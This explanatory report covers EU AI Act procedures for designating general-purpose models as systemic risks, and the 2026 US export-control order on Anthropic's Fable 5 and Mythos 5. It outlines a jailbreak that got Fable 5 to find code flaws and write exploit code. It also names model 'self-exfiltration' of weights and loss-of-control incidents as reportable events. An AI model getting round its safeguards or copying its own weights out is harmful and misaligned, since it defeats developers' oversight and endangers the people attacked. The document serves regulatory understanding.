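# Regulators' powers to designate an AI model as too powerful and to demand its logs, training data and access

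## What it means to designate an AI model

In AI law, designation is an official decision that a particular model belongs in a category subject to heavier duties than other models. The company responsible for a designated model must test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A regulator can examine the model more deeply than an ordinary one, sometimes with access to a working copy, and as a last resort can order the company to take it off the market.

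The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most complete written procedure for designating an AI model. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs the procedure through its AI Office and has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The United States has no federal statute written for this purpose, so officials there have turned to older laws.

### Model, product and company

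An AI model consists of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer processes huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. Some developers keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

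A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, unlike a model that only transcribes speech or plays chess. The legal definition, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires "significant generality", competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and suitability for building into other products. This wording leaves much open to interpretation, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, and 10^23 is typical for a model with about a billion weights. A model's actual abilities can override this test. A model trained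 with ten times that amount solely to transcribe speech doesn't qualify, but a smaller model does if it turns out to be good at many things.

A model is also only part of a product. It becomes an "AI system" under the Act once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A chatbot is a system in this sense, and so, on the European Commission's reading, is the typical AI agent. One model can be part of hundreds of products from different companies. Designation applies to the model regardless of which products use it, while the Act's separate rules for "high-risk AI systems" apply to products with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring.

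The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Another company that adapts the model normally doesn't become a provider; the European Commission counts it as one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission treats all versions a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a new version number does not by itself take a model out of the category.

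### Release and internal use

In ordinary speech, a company has deployed a model once people outside the company can use it. California's law on the most advanced models, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, uses the word in that sense. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by letting an outside party use, alter or copy it, or build it into other programs. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

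Most EU duties start from a different event, "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. The model can be supplied as a download, through a chatbot on a website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Confusingly, the Act also uses the word "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital that buys a chatbot, even if it built no part of the system.

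Developers often use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before its release, as Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Pistillo singles out AI research as a potentially concerning internal use, where a company uses its best unreleased model to design or train the next one.

It is not settled whether the EU Act applies to a model at that stage. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, exempts purely internal uses that no outside product depends on and that do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. But the definition in Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Pistillo argues that the provisions are consistent if they cover models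 used within a company's own systems and exempt those built and used solely for scientific research, but grants that the question remains open. California's legislators addressed internal use expressly. Large developers must manage catastrophic risks from it and send a state agency a summary of their assessments, by default every three months.

### Three ways to single out a model

The simplest way to designate a model is to set a threshold for the computing power used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and high-impact capabilities make it a model with systemic risk. Systemic risk is the law's term for a danger specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and able to spread at scale. California's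 threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The duties begin without an official's decision, and because developers allocate computing power before training starts, they can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and the European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy.

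Individual decisions are meant to cover models that the numerical threshold misses. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if, after an overall assessment against listed criteria, it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or on a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. This is designation in the strict sense, and it requires assessing the model itself. That takes time because someone has to collect test results and user figures, which the company may then dispute.

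Officials can also designate a model under a law written for another purpose. US export-control law allows the Commerce Department to send a single exporter an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a named item now needs a licence. In June 2026 the department used this power on two of Anthropic's models, then withdrew the controls within three weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented. Such an order can take effect at once, and officials don't have to write criteria for dangerous models first. This leaves developers without a published test to check their next model against.

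### What laws measure in place of "too powerful"

"Too powerful" is not a legal term. Legislators and officials have used four substitutes for it, which don't always apply to the same models.

Training compute is easy to estimate but gives little direct information about what a model can do. Tested capability is closer to what people mean by power. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. A US executive order of June 2026 focuses on cyber capabilities. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order's call for classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models", according to the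 law firm Pillsbury. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so only a voluntary framework supports the designation.

Reach is how widely people use a model. Under the EU's criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Article 51 of the Act refers to "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that reach alone could be enough for designation. The Act's definition of systemic risk suggests otherwise, because it ties that risk to high-impact capabilities, and a widely used model may have only ordinary ones.

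Danger to security depends less on the model than on who might get hold of it. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the June 2026 letter, reported that it was based on a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. By that standard, a government could restrict a model in one country but not in another.

### What a regulator can ask for

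Information about a model comes in layers, and each one goes further into the company than the last.

| What the regulator gets | What it can reveal that the layer above cannot |
|---|---|
| Published summaries | The company's public account of the model, which outsiders can compare with what they see |
| Internal documents | Design choices, test results and known problems that the company recorded but did not publish |
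| Logs (time-stamped records of what a model, its users or its operators did) | What happened in practice, including events that nobody wrote up |
| Training data | What the model learned from, and so where an ability or a fault may have come from |
| Queries to the model | How it responds to situations that the regulator chooses, including ones that no user has tried |
| Weights and internal systems | What it can do once testers strip out its safeguards or retrain it, and what goes on inside it as it produces an answer |

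Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most must also keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, which the AI Office can request. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

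The Commission has to make a request for information to get anything beyond the standard documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* doesn't mention logs or raw training data, but it might cover them as "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. This power applies to all providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission can demand documents about a model it has not designated.

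Designation expands the grounds on which the AI Office can get access to the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the documents prove insufficient. It can also evaluate models with systemic risk, and only those, to investigate the risk itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to cover source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The access can include every level that the provider's own employees have.

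The order of the layers is approximate. Anyone can query a public chatbot, but its logs may hold millions of private conversations. Formal access lets a regulator query the chatbot without the limits that apply to customers.

### One model from release to order

Suppose that a fictional Canadian company, Orrin Labs, trains a language model called Tern with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU Act, Tern is a general-purpose model, but its training compute is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so Orrin does not have to notify the Commission. In January the company appoints a representative in the EU, publishes its summary of the training content and releases Tern through an API, and the ordinary duties for general-purpose models now apply.

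By September, 14,000 European businesses have registered to use Tern. Outside researchers find that it discovers software flaws about as well as much larger models do. The scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert. The Commission weighs the test results and user numbers against its criteria and designates Tern as a model with systemic risk. From the day Orrin learns of the decision, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The Commission adds Tern to the public list that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* requires it to maintain.

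The AI Office then wants to know what Orrin knew, so the Commission sends Orrin a request for information, setting out its legal basis and purpose, the material required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Orrin hands over its test reports, which turn out to describe a version of Tern from before a major update.

Documents alone won't settle the matter, so the AI Office consults the board of member-state representatives and prepares its own evaluation. The Commission issues a decision requiring Orrin to provide the model's weights and an API connection without the usual safety filters by a set date. Independent experts run the tests and conclude that a user with little skill could get working attack code out of Tern.

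At this point Orrin can offer to fix the problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may make such commitments binding and close the matter. If Orrin offers nothing adequate, the Commission can require it to reduce the risk, restrict Tern's availability, withdraw it (stop further supply) or recall it (take copies already in use out of service). The Act calls these measures requests, but Orrin can be fined for not complying. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

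Starting six months after the decision, Orrin can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. Its duties continue in the meantime.

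## How the European Commission designates a model as a systemic risk

Under Article 51, as amended in July 2026, a general-purpose model enters the EU's systemic-risk category either automatically, normally by crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or through an individual decision by the European Commission. A model below the threshold could in principle also qualify automatically on its test results, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines left the choice of tests to later legislation. For now, such a model normally enters the category only through an individual decision.

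The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, they kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. The amendments did not change the threshold or the designation procedure.

### Estimating training compute

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a provider has to count more than the main training run. The European Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, but they explain how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Under the guidelines, the total generally covers all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of artificial training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains the model on the best ten, the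 computation behind all 100 counts. Computation for safety testing doesn't count, nor does computation for failed experiments that taught the staff something but didn't contribute to the model itself.

For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its weights on every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, in effect, the weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

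Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the threshold. Other models are "sparse", meaning that they activate only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose that a sparse model activates 37 billion at a time and trains on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

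This is about a third of the threshold. The result depends heavily on which parameter count goes into the formula. If the sparse model had 670 billion parameters in total, using that number would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines define the formula's parameter term as the total number of parameters, but they offer this short formula only for dense models. Their general method is to count the operations performed in training, which suggests using the active parameters for a sparse model.

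The two models trained on almost the same amount of text, but the dense one used eleven times as much computation. That doesn't necessarily make it the better model. If the sparse model performs just as well, it still has only the ordinary duties because it falls below the computation threshold. The Commission's power to designate individual models is meant for such cases.

Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

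A compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than the threshold of 10^25.

### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, says that a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training has finished. The Commission expects it to fall even earlier, as its guidelines ask providers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts and to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure.

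A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep adding up the model's training compute for as long as the model is in use. Suppose Orrin Labs first trained the fictional model Tern with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it used another 5 × 10^24 to improve Tern after release, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and Orrin would have to notify the Commission, even though neither round of training crossed the threshold alone.

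If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out, and it can fine the provider. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider may already have been breaking them for months. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* extends this power to models whose status was previously unknown.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

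### Arguing that a model doesn't belong in the category

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The standard for those capabilities rises as the field advances, so the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have a weak case if its model were among the best available, but a much better one if the leading models had moved well beyond it.

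The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question to succeed. The Commission asks for test results and strongly advises adding other details that bear on capability, such as the model's architecture, its training techniques and the tools it will probably use. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. If a provider notifies the Commission before training, there is no finished model to test, so it accepts forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models.

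A provider cannot avoid designation, or the duties that come with it, by pointing to its safeguards. If a model can write working attack code but a filter blocks most requests for it, the Commission's view is that the model still poses the risk and the filter is one of the measures for managing it. The provider can later use the filter to show that it is meeting its duties. This position makes sense because a filter can fail and a provider can remove it.

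Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The duties apply during this process and, if the Commission accepts the arguments, end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts that led it to accept the arguments change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

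### Designating a model individually

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, and it can draw on information the panel gathered itself.

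The panel can issue an alert only if a simple majority of its members supports it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules. With all seats filled, that means 31 votes. That threshold is fairly high for a warning system, because members who study biological risks, for example, have to persuade many colleagues from other fields. The regulation justifies the threshold by the possible consequences of an alert for the provider.

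An alert allows the Commission, after informing the board of member-state representatives, to use its investigative powers, such as requests for information, but doesn't oblige it to designate a model. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because Article 52 links designation only to alerts about a concrete risk and omits alerts that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. This probably makes little difference, since the Commission can take up any alert on its own initiative.

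Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | The number of parameters in the model |
| (b) Training data | The quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens |
| (c) Training compute | The number of operations, or an indication of it from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training |
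| (d) Inputs and outputs | The types of material the model takes in and produces, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type |
| (e) Capabilities | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the range of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to |
| (f) Business reach | Impact on the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
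| (g) End-users | The number of registered end-users |

Criteria (a) to (c) describe what went into the model. They give a mixed picture of the sparse model in the example above, which has an enormous total number of parameters but used modest training compute. A decision to designate it would have to rest mainly on (e), under which the Commission can consider what the model does, including its autonomy and use of tools. Autonomy is the ability to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Tools include web browsers and programs that run code, which let a model act on other computers. In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission states that autonomy and tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

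Annex XIII sets no minimum score and doesn't rank the criteria, so the Commission can designate kinds of model that legislators didn't foresee. But a provider whose model is below the compute threshold can't calculate in advance whether it will be designated, as it can calculate whether the model crosses the threshold. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by specifying the criteria more closely in a delegated act, a form of secondary law that it adopts itself. It seems unlikely to do so soon, because an internal note from early 2026 put the systemic-risk criteria among the items that the Commission had "de-prioritised", according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

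### The duties that follow

Article 55 imposes four further duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, sets them out:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- **Risk reduction.** It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
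- **Incident reporting.** It must keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies and report them without undue delay.
- **Security.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on.

The Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly enough to include major security breaches, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. The term also covers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

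A model above the threshold can fall under these duties much earlier than an individually designated one. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the main training run, and the provider has to assess its risks continuously from then on. Whether the Act can bind a company that never releases the model remains disputed.

Providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a harmonised European standard exists, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of this chapter of the Act. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate method. Most of the companies concerned have signed the existing code. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt a provider from the four duties.

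### Reassessment and the public list

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but Article 52 only requires the Commission to take the request into account. The Commission "may decide" to reassess the model, using the criteria in Annex XIII. If it keeps the designation after reassessing, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

This right applies only to models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that entered the category by crossing the threshold, even if newer models are now far more advanced. The provider can object when it notifies the Commission, but at that point the model may still be one of the most advanced in the world. Raising the threshold would be the simplest remedy for such older models.

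The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the list's first version.

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. As of early December 2026, its public pages on the Act show no individual designation, though it may have made one without announcing it. It also doesn't appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about self-improving AI and incidents in which developers lost control of models, but the Commission has not announced a qualified alert.

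Models above the threshold enter the category without a decision, so it may include models even though the Commission has designated none. The AI Office has been dealing with their providers informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with formal powers available if the talks fall short. But without a list, outsiders have to guess from compute figures which models are covered, and companies often don't publish those figures. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can't look up whether the stricter duties apply to that model.

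### The dispute over compute as a measure

Under Recital 111 of the Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya). Critics argue that the 10^25 FLOP threshold has become a poor predictor, because it misses some capable models and catches others that are no longer exceptional.

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, by its own account, had cost a fraction of what competitors spent. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The counting rules also leave a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count towards the new model's total, although the compute for generating non-public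 training data does. A developer can also make a finished model more useful by giving it better tools, which adds nothing to its training compute.

The second problem is that the threshold covers more models as computing power gets cheaper. When the European Commission first explained the threshold, it estimated that training a model that met it would cost tens of millions, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold within months. If many ordinary models are included, smaller companies will bear costs meant for the leading ones, and the AI Office will have to spread its staff across more models.

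The main advantage of using compute is timing, and this holds even if compute doesn't measure capability well. A provider can estimate compute before training begins, but can't test capability until there is a model, when the company may be weeks from release. Compute is also a single number that a small company can work out without specialist evaluators. The Commission relied on similar reasoning when it chose compute for its lower threshold of 10^23. For defenders of compute, the 10^25 threshold only determines which models officials consider first. Providers can object if it includes too many models, and the Commission can designate individual models that it misses.

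This is a good defence of the law's design, but the two corrections are unequal in practice. A provider whose model is wrongly included has good reason to object and knows the model better than anyone, but no provider has a similar reason to volunteer a capable model that falls below the threshold. The AI Office or the scientific panel has to notice such a model, gather evidence and act. There is no public record of the Commission ever having designated one, and until it does, which models are classified as systemic risks will depend mostly on the threshold.

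Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, California's figure, would exclude the 400-billion-parameter model but leave the sparse model even further below the line. Lowering it enough to include the sparse model would also bring in many weaker ones. If the two models are equally capable, they ought to be treated the same, but any threshold between their compute totals would treat them differently. The Commission would also need capability tests, which Article 51 allows it to add.

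Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now sits on the scientific panel, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but leaves the Commission to judge when that is.

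From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), coordinated a pool of experts on how to categorise models, and one of the six resulting reports deals with compute thresholds. Regnier said in 2025 that the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and by May its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, still set it at 10^25.

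## How the US executive branch singles out a model

In June 2026 the US executive branch used export-control law to single out two models in a letter to one company. It did this even though federal law has no compute threshold that triggers heavier duties and no list of criteria like the EU's Annex XIII. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a separate, voluntary system for testing models before release.

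### The June order and the shutdown

Anthropic, a US AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

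On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries the report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and risked criminal and civil penalties if it exported without one. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore covered a German engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa, even if she worked for Anthropic.

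The order did not bar US citizens from using either model, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking customers' passports at login wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people reach a model through another company's sales software or coding tool. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of people it never deals with. Its older models stayed available.

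### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick cited legal provisions on military-intelligence use but gave no facts showing why these two models fell under them. The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials and their allies told the press.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. A senior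 official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, describes a narrow jailbreak that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, even Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had said at launch that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard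 would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Officials were concerned that someone had got past the safeguards, while Anthropic looked at whether that person gained anything that other models didn't already offer. Anthropic has the better public evidence on that question. It named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but the government doesn't appear to have published a technical assessment that contradicts it. It is harder to judge from outside whether the company refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic complained about missing written details, but officials could already have asked for a fix.

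### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier to block the technique. It reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of the old safeguards, which another part had found inadequate two weeks earlier.

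Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense only because Commerce was now controlling who could use the model, and it knew the listed organisations but couldn't know the general public.

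On 30 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to say that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The export controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic had promised in return to report malicious use, search for security flaws itself and work with officials on later releases.

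### The "is informed" power

Export controls normally start from a published list. A company looks up its product's category to learn which countries it needs a licence to supply. The list has no category for model weights. The Biden administration created one in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can act without the list by sending an "is informed" letter. It sends the letter privately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters usually concern specific buyers,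 and public restrictions often follow them.

The June letter went much further, covering every foreign person in the world. The main regulation Commerce cited, section 744.22, is about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd for that reason. Lutnick didn't argue in the letter, as a defender might, that a worldwide ban is the only reliable way to keep an online service from users who can hide where they are, and that argument would justify restricting almost any online product.

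Commerce also cited a provision that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the same section of the law requires and, if it had not, on what basis it could skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Whether an answer from a model is an export

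Even if Commerce could control the two models as technology, it still had to show that using them amounts to exporting them. When a user sends a request to Anthropic's servers, an answer comes back, but the weights stay on the servers.

US export law can treat this as an export in two main ways. The first is sending or taking an item out of the country. The second is a "deemed export", in which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. How well the order fits these categories depends on what is transferred.

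| What happens | Does it count as an export? |
|---|---|
| A company copies the weights to a server abroad | Yes, since the model itself leaves the country |
| A foreign employee in the United States works directly with the weights | Probably, since access to the weights is probably a release of technology |
| A foreign user in the United States sends requests and reads the answers | Doubtful, since the user never sees the weights, architecture or code |
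| A user abroad does the same | Doubtful, since only the answers cross the border |
| An answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item | Arguably, since that information may itself be controlled technology |

The government's best argument for the doubtful cases is that access to a model can slowly transfer its technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory could send millions of questions to Fable 5, train its own model on the answers, and copy some of Fable's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this.

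The Bureau's past rules make it hard to treat a model's answers as a controlled release. In 2016 it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release and that potential access to technology isn't one either, because neither reveals the technology. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Its software rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a model's answers a controlled release.

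Another argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such software might qualify, and the user certainly receives it. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the argument supports a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their help with tax forms and poetry. To justify the broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

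*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out a practical defence of the order, as an export lawyer might make it. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and an official who believes that a jailbreak could give dangerous abilities to foreigners should stop the access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency if the power exists, but it doesn't show that Congress granted the power. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't go that far.

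Other statutes are not easy substitutes. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different law, which bars controls on "informational materials". The executive order on foreign threats to US communications technology was written mainly for imports.

As the rules are now worded, the objectors have the stronger case about ordinary users. The government would have a better case for a control limited to weights, but that wouldn't have served its purpose, because the public service would have kept running and the control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company needed to fix the flaw. Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework "facially plausible", and courts have not settled the question. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a US company that had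 built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### Executive Order 14409

Under the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, officials instead test a model before release, and the developer chooses whether to take part. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up two things.

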